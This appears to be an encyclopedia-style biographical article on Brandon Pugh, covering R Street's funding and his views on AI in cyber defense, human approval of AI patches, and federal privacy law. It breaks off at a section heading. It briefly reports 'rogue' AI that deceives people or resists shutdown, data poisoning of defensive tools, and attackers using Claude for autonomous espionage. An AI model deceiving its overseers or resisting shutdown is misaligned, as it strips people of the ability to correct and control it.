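# Brandon Pugh on artificial intelligence, cybersecurity and technology regulation

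## Brandon Pugh's career and the R Street Institute

Brandon Pugh is an American lawyer and Army reservist who became principal cyber advisor to the Secretary of the Army in June 2025. He had previously spent about three and a half years directing cybersecurity policy at the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank in Washington, D.C., where he wrote and testified on data privacy, cyber threats and artificial intelligence. Congress considered two national privacy bills in those years but passed neither, and it had begun to ask whether AI needed its own laws. Pugh worked on both issues. When he took the Army job, MeriTalk called him "a familiar face in Federal cybersecurity policy circles" in *Army Names Brandon Pugh Principal Cyber Advisor*.

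The move gave his opinions more practical weight, since the Army's cyber advisor reviews a budget, while a think-tank director can only recommend. His think-tank writing ends in mid-2025, and since then he has spoken as an official, sometimes with a caveat. In an August 2025 interview for Breaking Defense's *New Army PCA wants more AI-enabled cyber at the edge* (2025), he called one opinion about AI "more of my personal take than an Army take."

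### Career

Pugh started out in emergency management and in planning for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear incidents, according to *Brandon Pugh*, the R Street Institute's profile of him as a former director. He holds a bachelor's degree from The College of New Jersey and a law degree from Rutgers. He ran a homeland security advisory company, held a fellowship with the FBI and was managing editor of the *Journal of Law and Cyber Warfare*. He also held local, county and state offices, including vice president for legislation of the New Jersey School Boards Association, which represents nearly 600 boards.

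Technology law became Pugh's main subject in Trenton, where he was legislative counsel to the minority office of the New Jersey General Assembly, the state's lower house. He handled nearly all of the office's work on cybersecurity, privacy and emerging technology, and advised the 28-member Republican caucus on almost every other committee's business. This gave him experience with state technology bills before he went to Washington and argued for a national privacy law.

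Pugh joined R Street as a senior fellow and policy counsel, and became policy director of its Cybersecurity and Emerging Threats team in the first week of January 2022. The R Street Institute's announcement, *R Street welcomes Brandon Pugh as new director* (2022), listed his subjects as data security and privacy, national security threats, the effects of cyber risk on business, and diversity in the cybersecurity workforce, but did not include AI. ChatGPT came out that November, and the U.S. Army now describes his think-tank work as covering cyber and national security threats, data privacy and security, and AI. He thus came to AI from security and privacy, and his arguments about it draw on those two fields.

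As a think-tank director he appeared before at least two bodies of the House of Representatives:

- February 1, 2023: a subcommittee of the House Energy and Commerce Committee, for which R Street supplied a witness biography, *Brandon J. Pugh, Esq*.
- June 28, 2024: the Bipartisan Task Force on Artificial Intelligence, at a meeting on privacy, transparency and identity, where Pugh (2024), in *Submitted Statement of Brandon Pugh*, set out his views in writing.

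House leaders had created the task force earlier in 2024 to work out an American approach to AI. Its chair was Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and its co-chair was Ted Lieu, a California Democrat. Its final report made 85 recommendations across 15 issue areas, according to Steptoe's *Summary of the Bipartisan House Task Force Report on Artificial Intelligence*.

Pugh confirmed the Army appointment on LinkedIn on June 16, 2025, and Smith (2025) reported it two days later in *Army Selects Brandon Pugh as Principal Cyber Adviser*. He had served in the Army as a paratrooper and then as an international law officer, and had worked on the Army Cyber Institute's project on resilient infrastructure. He still teaches national security law at the Army's legal school as a reservist. His predecessor, Michael Sulmeyer, had left in 2024 to become the Pentagon's first assistant secretary for cyber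 policy. According to Breaking Defense, Pugh is the third person to hold the post and the first presidential appointee; Army officials picked the earlier two. Presidential appointees usually leave with the president who chose them, so the job is likely to be more political for Pugh than it was for his predecessors.

Congress created the position in 2020. The principal cyber advisor counsels the Secretary and the Army Chief of Staff on all cyber matters and puts the Defense Department's cyber strategy into effect within the Army. The U.S. Army lists the duties:

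- reviewing and certifying the Army's cyber budget;
- recruiting, equipping and training cyber forces, and judging how ready they are;
- acquiring cyber tools, and watching for security risks among suppliers;
- securing information systems and weapon systems;
- advising on electronic warfare, the contest over radio and radar signals, and on the Army's information operations.

To protect the office's standing, the law also requires its holder to rank at least as high as a three-star general, report directly to the Secretary, run an independent office and brief Congress. Budget certification is probably the office's strongest power, because most of the others are advisory and a Secretary may ignore the advice.

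Pugh still holds the post and is named on the Army's current page for the office. That page also carries a message from Adam Telle as acting Secretary of the Army, so Pugh has stayed on after the departure of Dan Driscoll, the Secretary he thanked for the job. Minton (2026), in *Army's principal cyber advisor recognized with cybersecurity visionary award*, describes Pugh accepting a prize from the trade publication CyberScoop on February 19, 2026, and telling a panel that his office led two of the Army's five key investment areas, cyber and electronic warfare.

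### The R Street Institute

R Street describes its mission as policy research and outreach to promote "free markets and limited, effective government." It has more than 70 staff and covers technology alongside fields such as energy, insurance, criminal justice and public health. According to its *About R Street*, former employees of the Heartland Institute founded it on June 1, 2012. Heartland, a Chicago think tank, had put up a billboard that spring with the face of Ted Kaczynski, the Unabomber, and a slogan mocking belief in global warming. Insurance companies that supported Heartland's Washington office took offense. Eli Lehrer, who ran that office, left with its staff and donors to form R Street, according to InfluenceWatch, a conservative website that profiles advocacy groups. R Street later supported a carbon tax, which most free-market groups oppose.

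The R Street Institute's best-known position on AI came from its technology and innovation program, whose leading voice on the subject was Adam Thierer. In its *Impact Report 2025*, the institute attributes the work to that program and takes credit for "originating the idea of an AI moratorium," meaning a multi-year halt to state AI laws. Pugh ran a separate program, so Thierer's arguments are not evidence of Pugh's own views.

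Nearly all of R Street's revenue comes from contributions. Its revenue grew from about $792,000 in 2012 to $15.1 million in 2024, and ProPublica's *R Street Institute*, a compilation of its tax filings, puts contributions at 99.2 percent of the 2024 figure. That share has been at least 97 percent in every year since the founding. R Street has said that the money comes from foundations, corporations and individuals, but federal law does not require such charities to name their donors publicly, and its finances page names none. It also states that it accepts no government funding. The one exception is a potentially forgivable federal loan it took under the pandemic relief program for employers. In its *RSI PPP Statement May 2020* (2020), R Street justified taking the loan on the grounds that the program was open to any similar business.

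The Hewlett Foundation's *R Street Institute* grant record lists $400,000 for the cyber program in August 2022, seven months into Pugh's directorship. In March 2024 the foundation added $1.25 million over two years for R Street as a whole. Its listed aims for its cyber funding include better data security and privacy, and ways to secure American supply chains "without stifling economic growth." Craig Newmark Philanthropies, the charity of Craigslist's founder, paid for projects to bring more diverse people into cybersecurity, as R Street announced in *Craig Newmark Philanthropies continues support of R Street's cybersecurity initiative* (2022).

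Critics of R Street's technology work point to Google as a donor. Google's 2025 list, *Trade Associations and Membership Organizations*, includes R Street among the groups that receive the most substantial contributions from the company's US policy staff. Google gives no amounts, and the list is very long. It also includes the American Civil Liberties Union, the Brookings Institution and the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank that has opposed R Street's position on state AI laws.

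In June 2021, before Pugh became director, R Street and 12 other groups signed a letter urging the House Judiciary Committee to reject two antitrust bills aimed at the largest technology companies. Gizmodo's *Here's Who Funds the Tech Think Tanks* accused every signer of taking money from the companies the bills would affect. That was an overstatement, because according to its own entry on Americans for Prosperity, that signer had no outright ties to them. Its evidence on R Street was that the group appeared on Google's donor list. The concern about conflict of interest is still valid, because a group that takes Google's money should disclose it when urging lawmakers to reject a bill that would restrain Google. R Street seems never to have answered this accusation directly, and it did not respond when the Daily Caller News Foundation asked about Google's giving in 2019.

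R Street has answered similar charges about energy. The American Energy Alliance (2014), which opposes carbon taxes, called it a "sword-for-hire" for climate activists because it had taken money from the Energy Foundation, a funder of clean-energy campaigns. In a rebuttal that InfluenceWatch reproduces, R Street replied that its donors' identity mattered no more to the argument than that of the Alliance's donors. Lehrer gave a more factual answer to a "front group" charge in a news story that R Street reposted as *Climate skeptics, seeing rising prospects for a carbon tax*. He said that most of the money came from insurers and other donors with no environmental agenda, and that he knew this because he had raised it.

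The first of those replies is weak. Earlier in 2014, R Street itself had published a blog post suggesting that two senators backed a wind-energy subsidy because of campaign money from the industry. It is just as fair to ask how money influences a think tank. R Street's more recent response is better. In the *Impact Report 2025*, it concedes that no research organization is entirely free of outside influence and cites internal safeguards, such as letting its scholars choose their research topics and using a set process to approve coalitions and bill endorsements. Outsiders can't easily check how well these safeguards work.

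The traceable funding for Pugh's program came from Hewlett and Newmark, neither of which sells AI systems or trades in personal data. But R Street can spend general contributions on any team, so Google's support is still relevant to his work. It justifies testing his arguments against those of people with other interests, but not dismissing them.

### How the United States makes technology rules

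Much of the American debate over AI is about which kind of rule to use and who should write it. Readers need to know the basic options to understand Pugh's positions.

A bill becomes law if the House and Senate pass it and the president signs it, or if two-thirds of each chamber votes to override a veto. The law then binds everyone it covers until Congress changes it or a court strikes it down. Most bills never become law. In June 2026, Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft of a Great American AI Act, which has no legal force unless enacted. The Washington Legal Foundation (2026) describes the proposed national framework as the latest attempt to override state AI laws.

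An executive order is a president's instruction to the executive branch. It can direct agencies to use powers they already have, but it cannot by itself create a new legal duty for private companies, and the next president can cancel it. President Trump canceled President Biden's main order on AI in January 2025. Trump's own order of December 2025 called for a "minimally burdensome national standard" in place of 50 state standards. He still needed Congress to create that standard, so the order provides for a recommendation to lawmakers, as noted in the AI Now Institute's *Fight Federal Preemption to Preserve Local and State Authority over AI Regulation*, which opposes the idea.

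Federal agencies fill in the details of the laws Congress passes. An agency can issue regulations that bind like law if Congress has given it the power, normally after publishing a proposal and taking comments. It can also issue guidance to tell companies how it interprets existing rules and what it is likely to take action against. Guidance is quicker to write and easier to withdraw than regulations, but it does not bind the public on its own. Agencies can also apply old statutes to new products. For example, the Federal Trade Commission can act against unfair or deceptive practices by AI companies under a general power Congress gave it long before those companies existed.

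The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Commerce Department, publishes voluntary frameworks for managing cybersecurity, privacy and AI risk. But a customer can require a company by contract to follow one, and a legislature can reward companies that do. Since 2018, for instance, Ohio has given companies that follow recognized frameworks, including NIST's, a defense against some lawsuits after a data breach.

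States have moved faster than Congress in passing laws on privacy and AI. Companies that operate nationally complain of a "patchwork" of differing state laws that they must follow at once. They usually ask for preemption, in which federal law displaces state law on the same matter. The Constitution ranks valid federal law above state law, but Congress decides how much state law to displace. It can set a floor and leave states free to be stricter, as federal health privacy rules do, or set a ceiling that states may not exceed. *Understanding the Proposed AI Moratorium* (Frazier and Thierer, 2025) describes a provision in the 2025 budget bill that would have stopped states and cities from enforcing laws on AI. Unlike a floor or a ceiling, the provision set no federal standard. The Senate removed it by 99 votes to 1 (Center for American Progress, 2025).

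A federal agency or a state attorney general may enforce these laws, and some statutes also include a private right of action, which lets individuals sue over violations. Businesses tend to fear these lawsuits more than they fear regulators, and disagreement over whether to allow them has helped defeat privacy bills that otherwise had bipartisan support.

Light-touch regulation is the usual name for an approach that relies on existing law, voluntary standards and narrow rules for demonstrated harms, and avoids licensing or broad new duties. It closely fits the mission of R Street, which Pugh introduced to the House task force with the standard line about free markets and limited, effective government. The label covers a family of positions and is not a quotation from Pugh. It fits his position on privacy less well, because he wanted Congress to pass a comprehensive law with duties for most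 of the economy.

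## AI in cyber defense and offense

Pugh's most direct argument that AI rules can backfire concerned cybersecurity. Usually writing with Haiman Wong, a fellow on his R Street team, he argued that AI already helps defenders of computer networks, and that criminals and hostile governments will use it whatever US law requires. Broad rules on AI could therefore hinder defenders more than attackers, who would ignore them. He concluded that policymakers should address AI's risks one by one, through voluntary standards and industry-specific guidance.

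The argument can hold even if AI helps attackers more than defenders overall, because a rule that kept AI from defenders would increase the attackers' advantage. But it holds only if the rules burden defenders more than attackers, which depends on how lawmakers write them.

### Uses and risks

The oldest use Pugh cited is anomaly detection, in which software learns what normal network activity looks like and alerts staff to departures from it. *The Transformative Role of AI in Cybersecurity*, a January 2024 R Street Institute paper, gives the example of a usually cautious employee who suddenly tries to send large amounts of data outside the company. Traditional tools search for signs of attacks that experts have already catalogued, so they tend to miss new ones. AI can also spot malicious code by comparing a file with large collections of harmful and harmless ones. After an alarm, it can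 sort through records to help analysts work out what happened and how to respond.

A digital twin is a virtual copy of a real system. A companion paper on future uses, also titled *The Transformative Role of AI in Cybersecurity* (R Street Institute, 2024), gives the example of a power company that could run thousands of simulated attacks on a copy of its grid without putting the real power supply at risk. The paper also anticipates "self-healing" systems that would find and patch their own flaws with no human involved, an idea Pugh later had to confront in the Army.

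*AI's key role in cybersecurity and national security*, a 2023 opinion article from the R Street Institute, reports that organizations took about 277 days to identify and contain a data breach in 2022, and that those using AI and automation saved an average of $3 million. The difference doesn't prove that the tools produced the savings, since companies that can afford them probably have better security in other ways too.

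Pugh and Wong also acknowledged that AI brings risks. Data poisoning involves tampering with the data a model learns from, while an adversarial attack gives a trained model inputs designed to make it err. Both can turn a defender's AI tool into a vulnerability. Attackers can also use AI, and Pugh and Wong noted that groups from China, Iran, Russia and North Korea had already used it for coding and research.

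### The cyber-AI working group

The R Street Institute convened its cyber-AI working group in September 2023 to study these uses and risks over six months. Pugh said at the launch that policymakers had to weigh AI's benefits while "addressing concerns in an even-handed manner." He was one of three R Street members, with Amy Chang and Adam Thierer. The other twelve were:

- from universities and research centers, Karen Guttieri of the Army Cyber Institute, Ram Shankar Siva Kumar of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, Jessica Newman of the University of California, Berkeley, and retired Lt. Gen. Jack Shanahan of the Center for a New American Security;
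- from advocacy and trade groups, Samir Jain of the Center for Democracy and Technology and Paul Lekas of the Software and Information Industry Association;
- from companies, Charley Snyder of Google, Sam Kaplan of Palo Alto Networks and Mike Weigand of Shift5;
- from Congress, Rob Hicks of Jay Obernolte's office, Collen Lewis of Senator Joe Manchin's office and Olivia Trusty of the Senate Armed Services Committee's minority staff.

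The members from companies and Congress served only as advisers, but Google and Palo Alto Networks sell AI security products, and Google gives money to R Street. Jain and Newman came from organizations with no products to sell.

The work took longer than planned. In a résumé filed with the House of Representatives, Wong (2026) wrote that it lasted nine months, which matches the time from the launch to the last papers in May 2024. The monthly meetings ended earlier. In the 2024 WE'RE IN! podcast episode *Amy Chang on squaring cyber policy with real-world threats*, Chang said the meetings had just ended and the team was still writing its recommendations.

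The web page of the R Street Cybersecurity-Artificial Intelligence Working Group lists seven papers. The R Street Institute describes them as "inspired by discussions" in the group, so they are better evidence of the institute's position than of Pugh's own. Two cover uses of AI and two cover its risks. R Street's *Harnessing AI's Potential* sorts the risks into misuse of data, irresponsible uses such as biased decisions and deepfakes, security breaches, user and system errors, and safety harms, including "rogue" AI that deceives people or resists being shut down.

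A fifth paper, the R Street Institute's *Balancing Risk and Reward*, covers risk tolerance, the amount and kind of risk an organization decides in advance to accept when it uses a system. It favorably describes NIST's voluntary framework for AI risk, then compares three stronger measures: government licenses for high-risk AI, liability for companies whose systems cause harm, and liability that rises with the danger of the product. R Street finds drawbacks in all three, such as delays and compliance costs that large companies can absorb more easily than small ones. The idea's practical use is limited because the paper names no level of risk that would be too high, so two organizations could follow its advice and reach opposite decisions about the same tool.

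The last two papers, the R Street Institute's *Assessing the Current State of AI-Cybersecurity Governance* and the R Street Institute's *Advancing AI Security Through Strategic Governance*, contain most of the recommendations:

- pay for research into reliable ways to measure the security of AI models and their data;
- write AI security frameworks for individual industries;
- modernize old computer systems that cannot support AI security tools;
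- train the cybersecurity workforce, especially in government and the military, to use AI within legal limits;
- clarify what researchers may lawfully do when they test AI systems for flaws.

The most concrete proposal was clear legal protection for outside researchers who test AI companies' products. Some companies' policies discourage such testing, because a tester might lose an account or face legal action. Protection would help defenders without giving attackers anything they don't already have.

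The group's experts held discussions but ran no experiments and measured nothing, so its papers can't show how much AI helps defenders or whether it helps attackers more. When the podcast's host asked Chang where the group stood on that question, she replied that it depended on the application and "can go either way."

### The January 2025 priorities paper

Wong and Pugh turned much of this into advice for the second Trump administration and the new Congress in the R Street Institute's *Key Cybersecurity and AI Policy Priorities for Trump's Second Administration* (2025). Wong's résumé and a news report that the institute reposted both credit the paper to the two of them. Wong and Pugh asked for voluntary best practices from NIST, limits on acceptable risk for federal agencies, and security frameworks for each industry. They also warned against "inadvertently limiting AI uses in cybersecurity,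 as some proposals have done," but did not name the proposals, which makes the warning hard to check.

Beyond defensive measures, Wong and Pugh recommended that the Defense Department work with agencies such as the National Security Agency to expand its offensive cyber capabilities "to improve deterrence and attribution." Deterrence here means discouraging attacks by threatening to respond in kind, and attribution means identifying who carried one out. They gave the recommendation one sentence and did not explain how a larger offensive force would achieve either aim or discuss the danger that an operation might escalate. Chang was more cautious in her 2024 podcast interview. She expected a second Trump administration to be more willing to use offensive cyber capabilities, with less thought about the consequences.

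The paper's most striking factual claim was that AI "has already compressed cybersecurity incident analysis time from minutes to milliseconds." The phrase goes back at least to the R Street Institute's January 2024 paper on current uses, which listed such a reduction among the things AI *could* lead to. A year later, Wong and Pugh said it had already happened. Neither paper gave a measurement. In March 2025, Wong and Pugh softened the claim, telling the White House that AI tools "can" do this (R Street Institute, 2025).

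A program may sort a single event in milliseconds, but analysts usually need much longer to understand a whole incident. IBM's results give a more believable idea of the benefit. According to SoS-VO's *AI Assistance Cuts Alert Triage Times in Half*, a summary on a security research site, IBM's security service reduced the average time for sorting alerts by 55 percent in its first year of using AI, which would cut ten minutes to four and a half. This is a vendor's figure and may overstate the benefit, yet it is still far below what Wong and Pugh described.

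### Human decisions in the Army

Pugh moved to the Army five months after the priorities paper. In an August 2025 interview with Breaking Defense, he said the service should use AI in cyber operations and not only in its office systems. His personal view was that AI shouldn't replace people "yet" and that "a human should be the actual decision maker." He imagined AI searching code for flaws and flagging them for an operator before anyone patched them, because "you can envision it going the wrong way." *Army’s new cyber advisor sets tone for priorities* (Lacdan, 2025) reported that he wanted to strengthen both offensive and defensive capabilities.

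His office took up the question of human control again on April 27, 2026, when it hosted 14 technology executives at the Pentagon for a half-day tabletop exercise, a structured discussion of an imagined crisis. Their companies included Amazon Web Services, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI, CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, according to the U.S. Army's *Army convenes industry leaders for AI tabletop exercise focused on cyber defense* (2026). In the scenario, set in 2027, an enemy used AI to attack Army networks continuously during a crisis in the Indo-Pacific, adapting faster than human defenders could respond.

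Two days later Pugh asked reporters, "Should the degree of human involvement vary based on the situation we're in?" He suggested that the Army might accept more risk under heavy attack in wartime than in peacetime. He said AI was already good at detecting intrusions, and the Army now needed AI agents, programs that can act on their own, to respond to them. These remarks, reported in Breaking Defense's *Army plans fast follow-up to AI cyber wargame with industry*, go further than his 2025 position, although the word "yet" had left room for the change. He raised the point about human involvement as a question, however.

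Lt. Gen. Christopher Eubank, who leads Army Cyber Command, called it "just unrealistic" to tell people to patch faster when AI can find and attack flaws so quickly. He said his staff would work out how much risk to accept from AI agents in different circumstances. Axios' *Army turns to tech giants to map out AI cyber defenses* (2026) reports that he also warned that the Army would fall behind if it used AI only to assist people. The Army planned to test tools with two units and run pilots of 30 to 90 days.

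The exercise was useful for collecting ideas, but it is weak evidence that the tools work. It was a seminar in which executives offered suggestions and officers asked questions. The Army had asked the executives to identify existing products, and many of them sell such products. The pilots should provide better evidence if the Army also counts the times an agent does harm.

### When a person must approve the patch

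The question of human approval is hard to settle. Suppose an AI tool finds a flaw in an Army supply system at 2 a.m. and writes a patch within minutes. The officer who must approve it arrives at 8 and needs two hours to test it, so the patch goes in at 10. If attackers also discover the flaw at 2 and can exploit it within four hours, the system is exposed from 6 until 10. A faster tool would barely help, because approval causes nearly all the delay. An officer on night duty could test and approve the patch by 4, before the attackers were ready, but could not do the same for two hundred flaws found that night.

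Skipping the approval has its own danger, since a faulty patch could shut the system down. The Army would have to compare two expected losses:

- Waiting costs the chance of an attack before 10 a.m., multiplied by the damage it would do.
- Acting at once costs the chance that the patch is faulty, multiplied by the damage from a shutdown.

In an invented example, a break-in does 100 units of damage, a shutdown does 40, and 5 percent of patches have faults that the officer would catch. The expected damage from acting at once is then 2 units. In peacetime, with a 1 percent chance of attack, the expected damage from waiting is 1 unit, so the officer should decide. In a war, with a 20 percent chance, it rises to 20 units, so the tool should go ahead. A shutdown also does more harm in wartime, but it would have to do more than ten times as much before waiting became the better choice again.

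This is the reasoning behind Pugh's question about wartime, and it fits the idea of risk tolerance. A commander could decide in advance which systems an agent may patch, and at what threat level. The agent could also take easily reversed steps, such as disconnecting a machine, and leave the permanent repair to a person. In both cases a human would still make the decision, but much earlier, and nobody would check the particular patch.

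The arrangement also depends on the 5 percent figure being right. *Making AI Work for Cyber Defenders*, a 2026 report from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, describes attacks that turn defensive AI against its owner. An enemy who manipulated the tool could make its mistakes far more common just when the Army trusted it most. The risks that Pugh and Wong acknowledged in 2025 are therefore a strong reason to limit what agents may do alone, at least until the Army has tested the agents against people trying to fool them.

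### The evidence from 2026

Pugh was right that AI helps defenders, but recent evidence suggests that it helps attackers more for now. The National Academies' *Implications of AI for Cybersecurity* (2026), a rapid review by experts, found that advances in AI are likely to favor attackers in the near term. AI can reduce the number of steps in an attack, while defenders still have to check alerts, coordinate teams and repair systems without breaking them. Defenders must also protect everything, because an attacker needs only one success. The finding is a forecast, and the experts acknowledged that no widely accepted method exists for measuring AI's performance at attack or defense.

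Their long-term view was more favorable to Pugh's position. Defenders can see inside their own systems, so AI that continuously checks and repairs those systems could eventually give defenders an advantage that attackers would struggle to match. Galvin (2026), in *AI Will Elevate Near-Term Cybersecurity Risks*, quoted co-author Paul England as "cautiously optimistic" about the long term.

CSIS agreed that AI could transform defense but said this would not happen automatically. The best results so far come from pilots and controlled settings, and defenders who keep working at human speed will not patch flaws before attackers exploit them. The benefits will also reach organizations unevenly, since a small water utility can't hire the staff that Google can. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025), a paper on organizations that spend little on security, found that AI would leave them much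 more exposed and that better defensive tools would help only a little.

Claude Mythos Preview, a model from the AI company Anthropic, was an early sign of how the balance was shifting. Anthropic restricted it in April 2026 because of its hacking ability and shared it with selected organizations so they could secure their software. According to CSIS, it could find and exploit previously unknown flaws in essential software that had been in use for years. *The AI Security Landscape*, testimony from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, calls the latest models' cyber abilities extraordinary but in line with the existing trend.

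Aspen Digital, a technology policy program, found that Mythos and other new models had made it possible to find more flaws, and find them faster, but had not sped up repairs. If that is correct, better detection alone will mostly increase the number of flaws defenders still have to fix.

Pugh was only partly right when he and Wong told the White House that adversaries would misuse AI "regardless of any restrictions imposed domestically." After a congressional hearing in December 2025, Rob Lee of the SANS Institute, a security training organization, described how a Chinese state-sponsored group had used Anthropic's Claude in a largely autonomous spying campaign against about 30 targets. Those attackers depended on an American product, and US law can require its maker to watch for misuse and close accounts.

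Such control probably won't last, because anyone can download an open-weight model and run it without the developer's supervision. Aspen Digital said these models were close to matching closed ones. The National Academies concluded that limits on access may gain time but are unlikely to be complete or durable. Even a few months would help if defenders used them to patch vulnerabilities.

The claim that broad rules hinder defenders more than attackers has the least evidence, since none of these studies measured the effect of an AI law on defenders. It is plausible for some rules, such as a ban on using AI to search for software flaws, which would stop law-abiding security teams but few criminals. But lawmakers can avoid the problem by exempting defensive work. The working group's own closing paper noted that Colorado's 2024 AI law did not treat cybersecurity uses as high-risk. Anthropic's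 limits on Mythos, although voluntary, also show that a restriction can favor defenders if it gives them access first.

Some experts disagree with Pugh's preference for handling risks one by one. Ilona Cohen, a technology lawyer interviewed in The Regulatory Review's *Improving Regulation of AI and Cybersecurity* (2025), wants baseline standards for all AI systems and continual testing for flaws because, she says, rules aimed at today's technologies age quickly. Security experts on a panel covered in the Harvard Gazette's *Time for government, business leaders to figure out AI cybersecurity regulation* (2026) also thought it was time to regulate. CSIS wants Congress to require, or at least strongly encourage, thorough checks of government and civilian networks, and it supports the government's plan to review powerful models before release.

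These proposals are more compatible with Pugh's than they first appear. In the R Street Institute priorities paper, he and Wong were open to uniform baseline security requirements across industries if companies of every size could reasonably meet them. They were writing about cybersecurity rules in general and preferred voluntary frameworks for AI. That distinction is hard to defend now that AI tools run inside the networks those rules would protect. A power company could meet a common minimum and still follow guidance written for its industry. The minimum would matter most for poorly protected organizations that have ignored voluntary advice for years.

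## Privacy law as a national security measure

Pugh's main cause at R Street was a comprehensive federal privacy law, which he defended largely on national security grounds. Foreign governments can use data on Americans to find soldiers, blackmail officials or identify spies, and American companies often collect more data than they need. If the law made companies collect less data and protect it better, China would have less to buy or steal.

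The argument for privacy law as a national security measure is strongest for data that brokers sell openly and weaker for stolen data. It gives little support to preemption, which Pugh always treated as essential.

### The February 2023 testimony

Pugh made this case to a House subcommittee at a hearing on competition with China. In *Economic Danger Zone*, Pugh (2023) described adversaries obtaining Americans' data by hacking, by buying it and potentially through apps such as TikTok. He quoted Christopher Wray, then director of the FBI, as saying that China had stolen more American data than all other countries combined. Such data can reveal a person's health and movements. Pugh said that an adversary could piece it together to identify intelligence agents, and that it could help target people in the war in Ukraine with disinformation or even violence. Asked about the consequences of delay,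 he said a law would protect groups including military members and the intelligence community, according to the R Street Institute's *House Subcommittee on Innovation, Data, and Commerce Hearing Overview*.

His model was the American Data Privacy and Protection Act (ADPPA), a bipartisan bill that a House committee had approved by 53 votes to 2 in July 2022. He relied on four of its provisions:

- **Data minimization.** A company could collect, use or transfer only the data reasonably necessary for a product or service the person had requested, or for one of 17 listed purposes, such as preventing fraud.
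- **Notice.** A company's privacy policy had to disclose whether anyone in China, Russia, Iran or North Korea could get access to the data.
- **Security standards.** Companies had to take reasonable precautions, which varied with their size and the sensitivity of their data.
- **Preemption.** The federal law would displace most state privacy laws, so that one standard applied everywhere.

Washington was then debating whether to ban TikTok or require it to keep American data under supervision. Pugh called either choice "only a partial solution" because TikTok was one app from one country, and others would follow. He added that connected devices such as baby cameras and robot vacuum cleaners could also be used to spy on people. He admitted that a privacy law might not fully solve the problem either, because some people would ignore it and others would still steal or buy data.

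### A military base as a test case

Suppose a weather app records the precise location of 2,000 people at a military base every few minutes and sells the records to a data broker. After three years, the broker can tell where each person sleeps, which building they work in and when a whole unit leaves. Brokers do sell data on service members. At a Senate hearing in July 2024, Senator Maria Cantwell said that they were selling it for as little as 12 cents, and that Duke University researchers had bought data on thousands of service members. Miller (2024), in *Transcript*, reproduces her remarks.

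The *American Data Privacy and Protection Act* (ADPPA) would have had its greatest effect on data collection. The bill treated precise location as sensitive (U.S. House of Representatives, 2022). A company could collect it only when strictly necessary for a service the person had requested or for certain listed purposes, which did not include targeted advertising. The app could use a phone's location to show a forecast, but could not log it all day for advertisers. The broker would face the same test, because the bill counted buying data as collecting it. Nobody at the base had asked the broker for a service, so it would need another permitted purpose, such as fighting fraud.

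The broker would have to secure any location data it lawfully held and delete it once the purpose for holding it had ended. The bill excused small businesses from many of the detailed security duties, unless they earned more than half their revenue from transferring data. This exception fit Pugh's observation that some small brokers had the worst practices.

A company would usually need each person's express consent to sell the records. The notice rule would add little, since it required disclosure but did not forbid a sale to China. People at the base would be unlikely to read the privacy policy of a broker they had never heard of, and Pugh later said that most Americans accept such notices without reading them. A foreign buyer could also use an American front company. Preemption would not stop any sale by itself, but a national law would protect bases in states that had no privacy law.

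A hacker who broke into the app would still get whatever data it had kept. Keeping one day of locations instead of three years would reduce the amount stolen to about a thousandth, but even one day could show who works in a sensitive building. Some services also need longer records, such as a map app that stores a user's past trips on request.

The bill also excluded government bodies, which hold some of the files that would do the most damage if stolen. In 2015 the government disclosed that hackers had taken records on about 22 million people, including security-clearance files, from its personnel agency. American officials blamed China for the theft, which ADPPA would not have prevented. Wray's warning was about stolen data, so it is better evidence of the danger than of how much Pugh's remedy would help.

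### The 2024 limits on sales

President Biden ordered restrictions on bulk sales of sensitive data to hostile countries in February 2024. Pugh called the order "a step in the right direction" in a news story that R Street excerpted as *Biden order bars data broker sale of Americans' sensitive data to adversaries*, but he worried that badly written regulations could disrupt trade and ordinary business. That April, Congress passed the Protecting Americans' Data from Foreign Adversaries Act, which bars data brokers from selling Americans' sensitive data to China, Russia, Iran or North Korea, or to companies they control.

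Pugh objected that both measures dealt with sales but not with collection, use or security. He made this argument in *Brandon Pugh Statement for the Record* (2024), shortly before the statute passed, and repeated it in 2025. The example of the base supports him because the broker could still buy and keep three years of records, and a hacker could still steal them. But a ban on selling to China is a better defense against open purchase than ADPPA's notice rule, so the two approaches work best together.

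The statute has applied since June 2024, and the Justice Department's rules under the order took effect in April 2025. Neither limits how much location data an American company may gather for its own use.

### The compromises of 2022

Pugh's ideas for getting a privacy law through Congress came from a 2022 project by R Street and the Belfer Center at Harvard's Kennedy School. Its leaders were Tatyana Bolton of R Street, Lauren Zabierek of Belfer and Cory Simpson, an adviser to a congressional commission on cyber strategy. Pugh and Sofia Lesmes were co-authors. Pugh told Congress that the group had consulted more than 125 entities of varying ideologies. R Street's introduction to the project, *The Path to Reaching Consensus for Federal Data Security and Privacy Legislation*, counts "over 130 engagements," which may include repeat meetings.

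The group proposed that federal law preempt state rules on everything it covered, even where the state rules were stricter. States would keep their laws in ten areas, such as civil rights, criminal law and contracts. California's privacy law would get no special exemption. The Belfer Center's *Preemption in Federal Data Security and Privacy Legislation* also warned that many people would see a federal law as a step backward if it offered fewer protections than state laws.

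The other obstacle was the private right of action. The R Street Institute's *Limiting a Private Right of Action in Federal Data Security and Privacy Legislation* proposed a narrow version, under which people could sue over data breaches and other violations that had caused them measurable harm. For lesser violations, a court would normally order the company to comply rather than award money. During the law's first five years, companies would also have 30 days to fix a violation before a lawsuit could go ahead. Its authors shared businesses' fear of frivolous class actions but wanted individuals to have some protection if regulators failed to act.

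The Belfer Center's one-page summary also recommends $500 million and 500 staff over five years for a new privacy bureau at the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), a striking proposal from a project that R Street helped lead.

ADPPA contained a similar bargain. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Overview of the American Data Privacy and Protection Act, H.R. 8152* (2022), the bill preserved sixteen categories of state law and allowed individuals to sue starting two years after enactment.

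By March 2025 Pugh no longer offered a private right of action in exchange for preemption. In comments that he alone signed, the R Street Institute (2025) advised a House working group that Congress should avoid such a right because of "the potential for abuse," but still asked for strong preemption. Pugh may have judged that a Republican Congress would never accept private lawsuits. Even so, the new position offered much less to Democrats, who would have to give up state laws without gaining a right to sue.

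### APRA and the AI task force

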